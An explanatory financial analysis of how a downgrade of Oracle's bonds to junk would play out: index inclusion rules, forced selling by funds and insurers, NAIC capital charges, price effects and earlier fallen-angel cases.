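Index providers can also depart from their usual timetable. In 2025 the rating agencies cut Warner Bros Discovery, an American media company, to junk, leaving $14.3 billion of its bonds in need of new holders. Tracy reported for Reuters that ICE postponed adding them to its junk index until at least August while it reconsidered its entry criteria, because the company had just bought back some of its debt. Bank of America analysts expected Bloomberg to add the bonds a month earlier. They estimated that about 35% of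 junk-bond portfolios used ICE's indexes as benchmarks, so the delay affected many potential buyers.

Trading in the Warner bonds had also stopped for two weeks in June, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the index delay. But ICE's decision shows that a fallen angel can leave one index on schedule and still have to wait to enter the next.

### Oracle's weight and the issuer caps

Oracle, with $117 billion of bonds, was the second-largest non-financial borrower in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index in July 2026, after Amazon, according to The Next Web. If the index contained $7 trillion to $8 trillion of bonds, a reasonable range for the US investment-grade market, Oracle's weight was about 1.5% to 1.7%.

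The junk market is much smaller. ICE says its main US junk index contains over 2,000 securities with more than $1.5 trillion in debt. If Oracle's $117 billion were added to $1.5 trillion, Oracle would make up 7.2% of the total. Its share would be about 7.8% if the $10 billion of notes it set out to sell in November also qualified. For comparison, the Bank of America analysts expected Warner Bros Discovery to make up a little over 1% of the ICE index.

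These shares are approximate because the calculation uses the amount outstanding, while indexes weight bonds by market value. Oracle's share would be lower if its bonds traded below face value, as they might well do after a fall to junk, but it would still be very large for a single company in an index with thousands of bonds.

Many indexes limit the weight of any one company. The limit is 3% in the iBoxx global junk index and 10% in ICE's fallen-angel index. When a company exceeds the limit, the index provider counts only part of each of that company's bonds and raises the other companies' weights to make up the difference.

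A junk index with $1.5 trillion of other bonds and a 3% cap would count only about $46 billion of Oracle's debt, which is 3% of the resulting total. The remaining $71 billion would not affect Oracle's weight. A fund tracking that index would need to buy only about two-fifths as much Oracle debt as a fund of the same size tracking an uncapped index.

The difference is greater in a specialist index. ICE's fallen-angel index accepts only bonds that were investment grade when issued, and Oracle's existing bonds would meet that condition. The market for such bonds is small enough that ICE has a rule for adding other junk bonds if the index falls below $50 billion, to bring it back to $60 billion. If the index held $60 billion of other bonds when Oracle's joined, Oracle's would make up about two-thirds of it without a cap. The 10% cap would limit them to less than $7 billion.

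ICE's fallen-angel index would leave out any bonds that Oracle issued after becoming junk, unless ICE needed them for a top-up. By contrast, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *iBoxx USD Fallen Angels Index Methodology* admits new junk bonds from downgraded companies as well as their older ones, provided that at least $500 million is outstanding.

Caps protect investors in junk funds from depending too heavily on one company. But funds tracking capped indexes would buy only part of the debt that investment-grade index funds had to sell, and the part left over would grow with the size of the fallen angel.

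### The 2005 rule change

Bloomberg's corporate bond indexes descend from Lehman Brothers' indexes. Lehman changed its rating rule three times, and one more S&P cut to Oracle would have had a different result under almost every version.

| Period | Lehman's rule | Oracle at BB+/Baa2/BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 1988 | Average of Moody's and S&P, with half weight in each index if they disagreed about investment grade | Half in each index |
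| August 1988 to October 2003 | Moody's rating | Investment grade |
| October 2003 to June 2005 | Lower of Moody's and S&P | Junk |
| From July 2005 | Middle of Moody's, S&P and Fitch | Investment grade |

The last change came in a situation much like Oracle's. By January 2005 S&P was considering a downgrade of General Motors, and investors feared that the company's bonds would leave Lehman's investment-grade index. Fitch rated General Motors two notches above junk. Lehman had planned to discuss adding Fitch's ratings later that year, but after the press learned of this, Lehman held a conference call with its advisers on 24 January and announced the same day that it would add them from 1 July. This would allow General Motors to stay in the index after an S&P cut to junk if Moody's and Fitch did not change their ratings.

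Merrill Lynch, which then owned what are now ICE's indexes, had made a similar change a few months earlier. At the end of 2004, it began averaging three agencies' ratings instead of just Moody's and S&P's. That moved 17 bonds out of investment grade and none into it, so adding an agency does not always help borrowers.

Index providers still revise these rules. KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency, announced that Bloomberg would include its ratings in the rule for commercial-mortgage bonds from the end of June 2026. That change does not affect Oracle, but a provider facing the removal of one of its largest issuers could reconsider its rules and, like Lehman, would have a reason to.

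In *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014) used Lehman's change as a natural experiment. Lehman's label for 57 bonds would change from junk to investment grade, but the announcement brought no news about the borrowers and did not alter the agencies' ratings or how regulators treated the bonds. If the prices of those 57 bonds rose anyway, investors must have cared about the label itself.

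The study compared these bonds' yields with those of thousands of others, adjusting for differences in rating, maturity, industry and the borrower's finances. In the ten trading days up to the announcement, the relabelled bonds' yields fell 0.21 percentage points more than the others'. By 1 July the extra fall had reached 0.64 points. BB+ bonds then yielded about 0.5 points more than BBB- bonds, so the relabelled bonds had gained the full yield advantage of investment grade without an upgrade from any agency.

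A second comparison matched each relabelled bond with similar junk bonds that did not stand to benefit from Fitch's ratings. By July the relabelled bonds had returned about 3% more than their matches. The extra return was 4.7% for bonds with at least five years left to run. For shorter bonds it was only 0.5%, which could easily have been chance. Trading volume in the relabelled bonds temporarily doubled, and insurers and investment-grade funds bought unusually large amounts of them.

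Six weeks after the announcement, however, the extra fall in yields had shrunk to 0.09 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The large fall came over the next six weeks, when trouble at General Motors was unsettling the market. Chen and colleagues argue that the investment-grade label is worth more when junk bonds are doing badly. That is plausible, but all 57 bonds changed label under the same announcement, so it is difficult to separate the value of the label from the effects of other events that spring.

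Oracle's case would also differ because its label would get worse, not better as in 2005. Its finances would probably worsen too, so the 2005 figures cannot predict the whole rise in its yields. The change would also affect more debt. Press reports in 2005 valued the bonds that Lehman was expected to relabel at $33.4 billion, less than a third of Oracle's debt in the Bloomberg index.

Of the study's 57 bonds, 23 were too small to enter Lehman's investment-grade index even with their new label. Funds that copied the index had no reason to buy these bonds, yet the bonds' gains were not significantly different from those of the 34 larger ones. With samples this small, the test could have missed a moderate difference. But the gains on the small bonds suggest that other investors were using Lehman's label to decide what counted as investment grade. A change in Oracle's index rating could therefore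 also matter to funds that do not copy any index.

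## Which investors would have to sell

If enough agencies cut Oracle to junk, funds that track investment-grade indexes would have to sell its bonds, and so would some managers whose clients forbid them to hold junk. Most other investors could keep theirs, though US life insurers would need more capital to do so, which would give them a reason to sell.

On rough assumptions, investors would be forced to sell between $12 billion and $35 billion of the $117 billion of Oracle bonds in Bloomberg's index. A sale is forced if a fund's rules, an index or a regulation requires it, whatever the seller thinks of the price. Insurers might sell another $2 billion to $7 billion because of their capital rules.

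The range is wide because no public register lists all the owners of Oracle's bonds. Ranganathan names two holders, the fund managers T. Rowe Price and Neuberger Berman, but doesn't say how much each holds.

### Index funds

An index fund aims to match its index's return, so it has little reason to keep a bond that has left the index. Two of the largest bond index funds are the Vanguard Total Bond Market Index Fund, which tracks a Bloomberg index of US investment-grade bonds of all kinds, and BlackRock's LQD, which tracks the iBoxx liquid investment-grade index.

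Neither fund's prospectus requires it to sell a bond on the day the bond leaves the index. Each fund must keep at least 80% of its assets in the index's bonds, and each holds a sample of those bonds rather than all of them. If Oracle's bonds made up 1.6% of a fund and then left the index, the other 98.4% could still be in index bonds, far above the 80% minimum.

An index manager who kept Oracle's bonds after they left the index would be taking a risk that the fund's investors had not asked for. If the bonds then fell another 10%, a fund with 1.6% of its money in them would trail the index by 0.16 percentage points, which is more than LQD charges its investors in a year. Index managers would therefore sell close to the date of exit, even though their funds' documents give them some freedom.

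In *The Cost of Immediacy for Corporate Bonds*, Dick-Nielsen and Rossi (2019) studied bonds leaving the index that Bloomberg now runs. They chose these exits because index funds then need to trade at a known date for reasons unrelated to new information about the borrower. The funds sold to dealers around that date, and the dealers charged for taking the bonds at short notice.

LQD, an exchange-traded fund (ETF), could also get rid of its Oracle bonds without selling them. When a large dealer redeems ETF shares, the fund can hand over bonds instead of cash, and those could include Oracle's. The dealer would still have to find a buyer for them.

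### Actively managed funds

An active manager chooses which bonds to hold instead of tracking an index. Whether the manager must sell a bond that falls to junk depends on how much junk the fund may hold, which agency's rating counts, and whether the limit covers bonds the fund already owns or only new purchases.

The PIMCO Total Return Fund, one of the biggest active bond funds, may put up to 20% of its assets in junk. When the agencies disagree, PIMCO uses the highest rating, so the fund would count Oracle as junk only after all three agencies had cut it to junk. From the ratings of early December 2026, that would take a combined five notches of downgrades. Even then, the fund could keep the bonds if its junk holdings stayed within the 20% limit.

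Funds with "investment grade" in their names have less freedom to hold junk bonds, but they can still hold some. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires such a fund to keep at least 80% of its assets in the kind of investment its name describes. A fund with 97% of its assets in investment-grade bonds, including 2% in Oracle's, would still have 95% after Oracle fell to junk. If a fund drops below 80%, a 2023 amendment to the rule generally gives it 90 days to get back to the minimum. Many funds set tighter limits, but those often apply only when the fund buys a bond.

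The strictest terms are usually in private contracts. Pension plans, companies and charities often hire a manager to run a separate portfolio under written guidelines, some of which ban junk bonds outright. A typical contract gives the manager a few weeks or months to sell a bond that falls to junk, or requires the client's permission to keep it. The Oracle debt held in these accounts is the hardest to measure, because almost none of the contracts are public.

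Some of these clients would also be the first to have to sell. If a contract uses the lowest of the agencies' ratings, one more cut by S&P would make Oracle junk under it.

Active managers can sell before a downgrade to junk, and those who expect to be forced to sell after one have a good reason to do so. Each bond they sell early to an investor with looser rules reduces the amount of forced selling later. Managers' opinions of Oracle differ. David Brown, a senior portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, told Reuters that Oracle had the most strained balance sheet in its sector but that he believed it was committed to its investment-grade ratings. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, was wary of relying on future revenue from customers that do not yet generate free cash flow.

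A fund that is free to keep Oracle's bonds may still need cash if its investors leave. In *Investor Flows and Fragility in Corporate Bond Funds*, Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found that investors pull money out after poor returns more readily than they add it after good ones, especially when the fund's bonds are hard to sell. But a manager can pay departing investors by selling whatever is easiest to sell, which might be another company's bonds.

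### Pension funds and money-market funds

No general US rule requires a pension fund to sell a bond when it falls to junk. Federal law requires the managers of private-sector plans to invest prudently but sets no minimum rating. Public plans follow state law and their own policies. If a plan has hired an outside manager, whether the manager must sell usually depends on the contract.

Pension officials may still want less of Oracle's debt. Brad Briner, North Carolina's treasurer, chairs the authority that invests retirement money for the state's public employees. In the same Reuters report, he said that Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, had bet the company several times and succeeded, but that this was "always uncomfortable for bond investors".

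Money-market funds hold only debt due within about 13 months, so they own none of Oracle's thirty-year bonds, though they may own its commercial paper. US rules no longer tie their holdings to agency ratings. Instead, each fund must judge whether a borrower poses minimal credit risk. If it decides the risk is no longer minimal, it must sell the debt in an orderly way unless its board decides that selling would hurt the fund. Since much of this paper falls due within weeks, funds worried about Oracle would more often let it mature and not buy more.

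### How life insurers' capital rules work

Insurers have far more to invest than most kinds of bondholder. US insurers had $9.6 trillion of cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards. Oracle has sold a lot of long-term bonds, which life insurers especially like because they have promised payments decades ahead.

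Regulators require insurers to hold capital, meaning assets beyond what they owe policyholders, and to hold more of it against riskier investments. The amount required for a bond depends on its NAIC designation, which runs from 1 (safest) to 6 (in or near default), with letters for finer steps. BBB+, BBB and BBB- correspond to 2.A, 2.B and 2.C, and BB+, the highest junk rating, corresponds to 3.A. Supervisors also use designations for reporting and setting reserves, according to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds and private lenders.

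An insurer does not usually have to send a bond like Oracle's to the NAIC for assessment. The NAIC calls such bonds "filing exempt" and converts the agencies' ratings into a designation:

- If one agency rates the bond, its rating decides.
- If two agencies rate it, the lower rating decides.
- If three or more rate it, the second-lowest rating decides.

With three ratings, the second-lowest is the middle one, so for Oracle the method gives the same answer as Bloomberg's index rule.

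The current charges date from 2021, when an NAIC working group adopted bond factors from the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association (NAIC, 2021). The table applies them to $100 million of Oracle bonds, before tax and adjustments for the rest of the insurer's portfolio. It lists ratings in the order S&P, Moody's, Fitch.

| Oracle's ratings | Designation | Charge | Capital on $100 million |
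|---|---|---|---|
| BBB-/Baa2/BBB (early December 2026) | 2.B | 1.523% | $1.52 million |
| BB+/Baa2/BBB | 2.B | 1.523% | $1.52 million |
| BB+/Baa3/BBB- | 2.C | 2.168% | $2.17 million |
| BB+/Ba1/BBB | 3.A | 3.151% | $3.15 million |
| BB/Ba2/BBB | 3.B | 4.537% | $4.54 million |

A fall to junk, from 2.C to 3.A, would require another $983,000 of capital, bringing the increase since early December to about $1.63 million. The next notch down, from 3.A to 3.B, would require a larger addition of $1.39 million.

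Before 2021, the NAIC's capital charge was 1.3% for all bonds in the BBB range and 4.6% for all bonds in the BB range, so a fall to junk added $3.3 million to the capital required for $100 million of bonds. The NAIC has since split each range into three, which cut the increase at the boundary by about 70%.

The final charge also depends on how many issuers are in the insurer's bond portfolio. The NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2024), which sets out risk-based capital instructions for 2025, multiplies the bond charges by a factor that falls as the number of issuers rises. For an insurer with bonds from 200 issuers, the factor is 1.41, so a fall to junk would require $1.38 million in additional capital. With 1,000 issuers, the factor is 0.95 and the additional capital is $930,000.

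A further charge for concentration doubles the basic rate on an insurer's ten largest exposures. Bonds in designation 1 do not count towards the ten, but BBB bonds do, so Oracle could be among them before it became junk. If it were, a fall to junk would raise the insurer's total charge on Oracle's bonds by about twice as much as it otherwise would.

These charges then enter a formula that accounts for how unlikely an insurer is to suffer every kind of loss at once, so the insurer's total requirement rises by less than the charge on the Oracle bonds does.

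### Why most life insurers could wait

A life insurer generally values a bond in its regulatory accounts at close to what it paid, even if the market price has fallen, unless the bond is in designation 6 or the insurer no longer expects to get its money back. Suppose an insurer bought $100 million of Oracle bonds at face value and they now trade at 90 cents on the dollar. Selling would mean a $10 million loss, while holding would require roughly $1 million to $2 million more capital, which the insurer would still own but could not use to support other business. Selling makes sense only if the insurer expects the bonds to do even worse or badly needs the capital or the cash.

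By contrast, property and casualty insurers, which cover risks such as fires and car accidents, must carry a bond at the lower of cost or market value once it falls to designation 3. If the bonds traded at 90 cents on the dollar, such an insurer would have to record the $10 million loss whether or not it sold, so it would have less reason to wait.

State laws also limit how much junk an insurer can own. The NAIC's model law, which many states follow in some form, sets the limit at 20% of the insurer's assets. The limit restricts new purchases but does not force an insurer to sell bonds that were downgraded after it bought them. US insurers as a group are well below the limit.

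The NAIC could in principle raise the charge on an Oracle bond without any downgrade. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities*, an NAIC committee voted in August 2024 to let the association's staff, from 1 January 2026, set aside a rating they think is at least three notches too high. Such a large disagreement would be surprising for a company that all three large agencies rate investment grade, and the procedure is more likely to affect privately rated debt.

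Some of that private debt pays for data centres. Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* describes an NAIC inquiry into insurers' data-centre holdings. It also reports that private placements (bonds sold directly to a few large investors) rose from 18.3% of insurers' bonds in 2021 to 23.4% in 2025. An insurer that owns no Oracle bonds could still depend on Oracle's rent if it holds a bond that financed a data centre Oracle leases. The $117 billion excludes those bonds, so any sales of them would add to the estimate below.

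### What holders did with earlier fallen angels

*Forced Selling of Fallen Angels* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2008) used the trades that insurers must report to regulators to examine what they did with bonds that had just become junk. Insurers sold more of these bonds than usual but kept most of them. The paper also found little sign that the selling itself, rather than the bad news behind the downgrade, had pushed prices down.

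Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, used the same kind of records, from the first half of the 2000s, to study which insurers sold downgraded bonds. Insurers under more regulatory strain, such as those with less spare capital, were more likely to sell. The bonds with the highest estimated risk of such selling fell in price and later recovered, as one would expect if the sellers had been in a hurry.

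The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ambrose and colleagues study fallen angels in general, most of which are held by insurers that can wait to sell. Ellul and colleagues focus on bonds whose owners must sell quickly. Average selling can be small even when a few bonds are sold heavily.

For Oracle, the first study is probably the better guide to life insurers as a group, because the capital charge now rises much less at the boundary between investment grade and junk than it did when either study was done, and insurers could see this downgrade coming well in advance. The second study would become more relevant if Oracle fell during a general slump in AI investments, because insurers could then be losing money on other technology bonds and data-centre debt at the same time. That combination is realistic because OpenAI's failure to pay is one of the likelier reasons Oracle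 would fall to junk.

Neither study covers the investors who would now be most strictly obliged to sell. Bond funds are much larger than in the early 2000s and hold more lower-rated bonds. In *Investment Mandates and Fire Sales*, an analysis for the Bank for International Settlements, Aramonte and Eren (2019) found that BBB bonds had risen from about 20% of investment-grade corporate bond funds' portfolios in 2010 to about 45% in 2018. They warned that funds might have to sell quickly if many BBB companies became junk together. Those shares measure the funds' exposure to such downgrades and are not evidence of how much they would sell.

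### An estimate for Oracle

The calculation multiplies three things for each group of holders and adds up the results:

forced sales = Oracle's bonds × share the group owns × fraction the group must sell

All the numbers below except the first, $117 billion, are assumptions, chosen to give a low and a high case. Both cases assume that all the main investment-grade indexes drop Oracle. The insurers' share is 30%, slightly less than the one-third of investment-grade corporate bonds that Ellul and colleagues reported insurers held during the period they studied.

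| Holder | Low case: owns | Sells | Amount | High case: owns | Sells | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 8% | 100% | $9.4 billion | 15% | 100% | $17.6 billion |
| Active funds and accounts that ban junk | 10% | 25% | $2.9 billion | 20% | 75% | $17.6 billion |
| Insurers (under pressure, not forced) | 30% | 5% | $1.8 billion | 30% | 20% | $7.0 billion |
| Everyone else | 52% | 0% | 0 | 35% | 0% | 0 |
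| Total | | | about $14 billion | | | about $42 billion |

Without the insurers, the totals are about $12 billion and $35 billion. Including the $10 billion of notes that Oracle set out to sell in November would raise each figure by about 9%, if the same investors held them in the same proportions.

The estimate depends most on the accounts that ban junk. Index funds would sell nearly all their holdings in both the low and high cases, so the only uncertainty is how much they own. For the accounts that ban junk, both the amount they own and the share they would sell are uncertain, and together these change the result by almost $15 billion. The high case requires three-quarters of those holdings to be sold, even though many clients could give permission to keep them. The lower half of the range looks more likely because Oracle's trouble has been public for more than a year, giving clients time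 to agree on exceptions and managers time to sell early.

If S&P alone cut Oracle to junk, only accounts that use the lowest rating would have to act. If those accounts held a third of the bonds in the strict group, forced sales would be about $1 billion in the low case and $6 billion in the high case.

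## What the selling would do to Oracle's bond prices

Forced selling would probably push Oracle's bonds a few percent below the price justified by their risk of default, and its longest-dated bonds further below. In most past cases, much of that gap closed within months. Whatever bad news caused the downgrade to junk would be a bigger threat to bondholders, because a price drop that reflects a higher risk of default may not reverse.

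### How forced selling lowers a price

Most rating changes barely move a bond's price, because investors have already seen the trouble coming. According to *Is there value in fallen angels* (2020), a study by the Dutch fund manager Robeco, a fall from investment grade to junk is the exception, because investors whose rules forbid junk must sell quickly.

A fund that has to sell usually goes to a dealer, a bank that buys bonds with its own money and resells them. If one fund offers $20 million of Oracle bonds, the dealer may find a buyer the same day. But if fifty funds are selling in the same week, dealers end up holding more Oracle debt than they want and bid less for the next batch. The price keeps dropping until it attracts someone who hadn't planned to buy. Economists call this extra fall price pressure, and it can happen even if nobody's opinion of Oracle has changed.

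Momin's *Rising from the Ashes* tracks dealers' bond holdings around downgrades to junk. Dealers built up large holdings of the downgraded bonds just after the cut, when prices fell sharply, and then gradually sold them to new investors. Prices recovered over six to seven months as the dealers sold.

Most of the new owners would be junk-bond funds, especially those measured against an index that had just added Oracle's debt. Funds that buy only fallen angels would want it too, but they have little money by comparison. VanEck's *Fallen Angels Reclaim the YTD Lead as 2026 New Entrants Deliver* puts the bonds in ICE's fallen-angel index at $66.8 billion on 30 June 2026, a little over half of Oracle's $117 billion of index debt. Hedge funds rarely have rating rules and can buy before the downgrade, but will do so only if the price is low enough to compensate them for the risk.

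### Why the longest bonds would fall most

Oracle's thirty-year bonds with the 6.70% coupon pay $67 a year on a face value of $1,000. If one trades at face value with thirty years left, and buyers start to demand a yield of 7.70%, they could get $77 a year from a new bond at the same price. The Oracle bond would pay $10 a year less for thirty years. At 7.70%, those missing payments are worth $116 today, so its price would fall to $884, a loss of 11.6%.

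The full calculation, with interest paid twice a year, is:

price = 33.50 × [1 − 1.0385⁻⁶⁰] ÷ 0.0385 + 1,000 × 1.0385⁻⁶⁰ = $884

The bond's price is the present value of sixty interest payments of $33.50 plus the present value of getting $1,000 back in thirty years. When yields rise, a bond with the same coupon but less time to run loses much less value, because its owner receives below-market interest for fewer years.

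| Years left | Price when the yield rises from 6.70% to 7.70% | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $982 | 1.8% |
| 5 | $959 | 4.1% |
| 10 | $931 | 6.9% |
| 30 | $884 | 11.6% |
| 40 | $876 | 12.4% |

Yields would rise by different amounts at different maturities. If investors feared that Oracle would default soon, short-term yields could jump far more than long-term ones, and short bonds would lose more than the table shows.

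Long bonds also have fewer natural buyers in the junk market. The average duration of ICE's main junk index was about 3 years in June 2026, according to VanEck, so a one-point rise in yields would lower its price by about 3%. The thirty-year Oracle bond would lose almost four times as much. A junk fund that swapped some of its usual bonds for an equal amount of Oracle's long bonds would be much more exposed to interest rates and to Oracle's distant future, and would want a discount.

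A fall in price could be partly a fair response to risk and partly the effect of forced selling. Suppose the risk of default justified a yield of 7.70% after a cut to junk, but forced selling pushed the yield to 8.20%. The price would be $833 instead of $884, and forced selling would account for the $51 difference. The extra half a percentage point is a guess, though Chen and colleagues' study of Lehman's 2005 rule change found that the index label alone made a difference of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points in yield, depending on the date.

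An investor who bought at $833 and sold six months later, with the yield back at 7.70%, would gain about $50 on the price and $33.50 in interest, a return of 10%. That prospect attracts buyers. Most of the return comes at the expense of the forced seller, who took $833 for a bond worth $884.

### What happened to earlier fallen angels

No earlier fallen angel closely matches Oracle. The debt totals below for General Motors, Kraft Heinz and Ford in 2005 include all borrowings, while the others include only bonds.

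| Company | Cut to junk | Debt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | May 2005 | About $290 billion, including its finance arm | Bankrupt in June 2009 |
| Ford | May 2005 | About $160 billion, including its finance arm | Investment grade again in 2012 |
| Kraft Heinz | February 2020 | About $29 billion | Investment grade again in 2022 |
| Ford | March 2020 | $36 billion of index bonds | Investment grade again in 2023 |
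| Warner Bros. Discovery | June 2025 | $31 billion, of which $14.3 billion later needed new holders | Rallied on takeover reports in September 2025 |

Dubitsky has warned since December 2025 that Oracle could become the largest fallen angel in history. If it fell to junk, Oracle would almost certainly be the largest by the amount of bonds in the main indexes, with more than three times Ford's total in 2020. General Motors, however, had more total debt when it was downgraded.

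S&P cut General Motors and Ford to junk on 5 May 2005. The market had expected the cuts for months. *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2010) notes that the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting the likely General Motors downgrade in January.

Most of Ford's and General Motors' debt belonged to their finance arms, which lent money to car buyers. The carmakers could sell those loans or collect on them, but Oracle leases its data centres and cannot sell them, so in that respect it is in a worse position. Fallen angels also do not always recover. Ford regained investment grade after seven years, but investors who held General Motors' bonds until 2009 lost most of their principal.

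S&P and Fitch cut Kraft Heinz to junk in February 2020, just before the pandemic hit the markets. Its sales of ketchup and packaged food kept producing cash, which it used to reduce its debt, and it regained investment grade in two years. Oracle's software support business also produces steady cash, but the company is spending that cash and much more on construction. The agencies' forecasts imply that Oracle could not repay debt from free cash flow until fiscal 2029.

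In 2020, Ford fell to junk for a second time, which put 35 of its bonds into the junk indexes at the worst point of the pandemic. *Are Fallen Angels still angelic performers?* (Marshall, 2025), a study for the index provider FTSE Russell, calculates that a portfolio of those bonds returned 30.5% from its lowest point in March 2020 to its highest point by November 2021.

To make that much, an investor would have had to buy at the lowest price and sell at the highest. Nearly all risky investments also rose strongly over the same period. The Federal Reserve helped by including fallen angels in its bond purchases from May 2020, the first time it had bought corporate debt below investment grade. Marshall regards this as a precedent, but it would be a poor one for Oracle to rely on, because the Fed was trying to keep the whole credit market working and would have little reason to step in for one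 company that had overspent.

When Warner Bros. Discovery was downgraded to junk in 2025, the company itself removed much of the selling pressure. BondbloX's *Warner Bros downgraded to Ba1* reports that it planned to buy back about 40% of $36 billion of bonds with a $17.5 billion bridge loan from JPMorgan Chase. VanEck's *Volatile Quarter, But Fallen Angels Still on Top YTD* (2025), which puts the downgraded debt at $31 billion, reports that the buyback offer left most of the old bonds too small for ICE's fallen-angel index.

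Tracy reported that the spread on Warner's March 2032 bonds narrowed by 20 to 25 basis points after the cut because traders expected junk funds to buy the bonds. Oracle could hardly arrange the same thing, because it needs its cash and borrowing capacity for data centres, and buying back 40% of its index bonds at face value would cost about $47 billion.

Warner's longer bonds recovered later, on takeover news. Bloomberg's *Warner Bros.’ Win for Fallen Angel Debt* (2025) reports that Warner's 2042 notes rose by more than 13 cents on the dollar in two days, to about 82 cents, after reports that Paramount Skydance might buy the company. That works out at a fall in yield from about 8.6% to 6.9%. Paramount then had two investment-grade ratings, so bondholders were anticipating a stronger owner, and their gain isn't evidence that the junk market had finished absorbing the bonds.

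The takeover then helped turn Paramount into a fallen angel as well. Paramount's bonds fell about 15% in the six months before they joined ICE's fallen-angel index in March 2026, at an average price of 78 cents on the dollar, according to VanEck's *Attractive Setup in Fallen Angels* (2026). Their weight in the index immediately reached its 10% limit. The bonds of FS KKR, which lends to private companies, joined the same month after falling only about 3%.

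### How much of the fall comes early, and how much comes back

*Fallen angels* (Ben Dor and Xu, 2011) compares each downgraded bond with a group of its peers, because a simple before-and-after comparison of prices would mix the effect of the downgrade with other market moves. Robeco uses the same method and groups bonds by industry and credit quality. If an Oracle bond fell 8% while other BBB industrial bonds fell 3%, five percentage points of the fall would count as specific to Oracle. Robeco concludes that investors should choose among fallen angels rather than buy them all, since some recover and others stay weak.

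Prices usually start to fall well before the cut to junk. A 2016 study from Cass Business School, which Marshall cites, found that fallen angels lost 4.1% between 24 days before the downgrade and 7 days after it, then recovered most of the loss over the next 23 days. VanEck's recent cases suggest a longer decline. Bonds of Whirlpool, the appliance maker, fell 6% to 10% in the six months before they entered the index in May 2025 (VanEck gives both figures), and regained 3.5% in June.

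Bond prices can reach their low point months before a downgrade. The spread on bonds from Hudson Pacific Properties, an American office landlord, reached 860 basis points, compared with an average of around 500 for junk bonds, about three months before Moody's cut the company to junk in July 2023. Its bonds were already rallying when the downgrade came. Marshall attributes such early moves partly to hedge funds and other investors who trade on the gap between a company's rating and its actual risk.

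But the month of the downgrade is still risky. Loomis Sayles (2017), a fund manager, built one index of bonds cut to junk in the current month and another of bonds cut one to twelve months earlier. The first index was much more volatile than the second and more often did much worse than the junk market as a whole.

Estimates of recovery time range from weeks to more than half a year. In *Fallen Angels*, a note from the investment firm Russell Investments, Pringle (2026) says much of the rebound used to come within three to six months, but recoveries have recently taken about 25% longer because the companies falling to junk are larger. At that pace, much of the rebound would take roughly four to seven and a half months, close to Momin's estimate. Cass's estimate is much shorter, probably because its narrower window leaves out most of the earlier slide.

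Several of these figures come from firms that sell funds or indexes of fallen angels. VanEck runs such a fund, and a fund tracks FTSE Russell's index. The figures may well be right, but these firms have an interest in showing that fallen angels recover.

### Whether the rebound proves that sellers moved the price

Ellul and colleagues treat the later rebound in downgraded bonds as a sign that forced selling had pushed prices too low. Prices fell and rebounded more when insurers were in difficulty and other buyers were short of capital.

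Ambrose and colleagues doubt this interpretation. They point out that a downgrade often brings bad news as well as forced sales, and that prices may rebound because later news is better. To separate the effect of forced sales from that of news, they looked for downgrades that gave investors no new information. They counted a downgrade as old news if the company's shares moved no more than usual, compared with the market, from the day before the announcement to the day after.

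They then compared prices at which insurers sold the bonds in the two weeks before the downgrade with prices in the two weeks after, and subtracted the return on similar bonds. When investors already expected the downgrade, price pressure was negligible, even though insurers were selling heavily. Dealers knew that the insurers were only following their rules and had no private information, so they did not need to bid low to protect themselves. Insurers seem to have understood this, because they did most of their selling after the downgrade and were more inclined to wait when it was widely expected.

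This is good evidence that a well-signalled downgrade does less damage. But the two-week window misses any pressure that builds up earlier, and the studies above suggest that a lot of it does. The data also stop in 2008 and cover only insurers.

Investors would learn little from a cut to junk if Oracle's leverage simply drifted past S&P's limit and the other agencies followed. Oracle's bonds already had junk-like yields in early August, so holders may have already taken much of that loss. If OpenAI instead stopped paying Oracle, most of the fall in bond prices would reflect a real loss of value, which holders might not recover by waiting.

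CFA Institute's *The Impact of Fallen Angels on Investment Grade Corporate Bonds Portfolios* (2015) summarises European research that also found a link to market conditions, with prices falling further after a downgrade if credit spreads across the market had widened in the month before. Bonds kept losing value in the month before they left the index, showed no unusual price movement around the exit itself, and gained afterwards. The size of the bond issue made no difference to the reaction, which is encouraging for Oracle, though no European company in that period had close to $117 billion of bonds.

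### Could the junk market absorb Oracle?

Oracle's index debt equals almost 8% of the debt now in ICE's main US junk index. Insight Investment's *Don’t sleep on fallen angels* puts downgrades to junk in a normal year at $40 billion to $50 billion. Bloomberg's *More Bonds Are Being Cut to Junk* (2025) cites a Barclays count of $42 billion for the first ten months of 2025 and only $6 billion for 2024. Oracle's fall to junk would alone add between two and three normal years' worth at once.

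But junk investors would not have to buy all $117 billion. The sales estimated earlier, including those by pressured insurers, total $14 billion to $42 billion, or 0.9% to 2.8% of the junk market. That is a lot for dealers to handle in a few weeks, but the market could absorb it.

If every junk investor followed an index with a 3% issuer cap, they would buy at most about $46 billion, slightly more than the high estimate of sales. But many junk investors ignore index weights or follow a different index. If half the market followed the cap, those investors would buy at most about $23 billion, enough to cover the low estimate of sales but not the high one. Investors without such limits would have to buy the rest, and they would not rush to do so.

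Junk funds would need to sell other companies' bonds to buy Oracle's, unless their own investors gave them new cash. Those sales would shift some of the pressure to junk borrowers that have nothing to do with AI. Caps on how much Oracle debt the funds can hold would reduce the pressure on those borrowers but increase it on Oracle's bonds, because the funds would buy fewer of them.

MoneyWeek's *What are “fallen angels”?* quotes Nick Kraemer of S&P as saying, after an earlier wave of downgrades, that the junk market "appears to have comfortably absorbed" debt recently cut from the BBB range. Pringle adds that trading has improved. Investors can now sell a whole basket of bonds in one transaction, and dealers can pass on some of their risk through exchange-traded funds. These methods make bonds cheaper to trade but do not create buyers, and Pringle finds that large fallen angels are taking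 longer to recover despite them.

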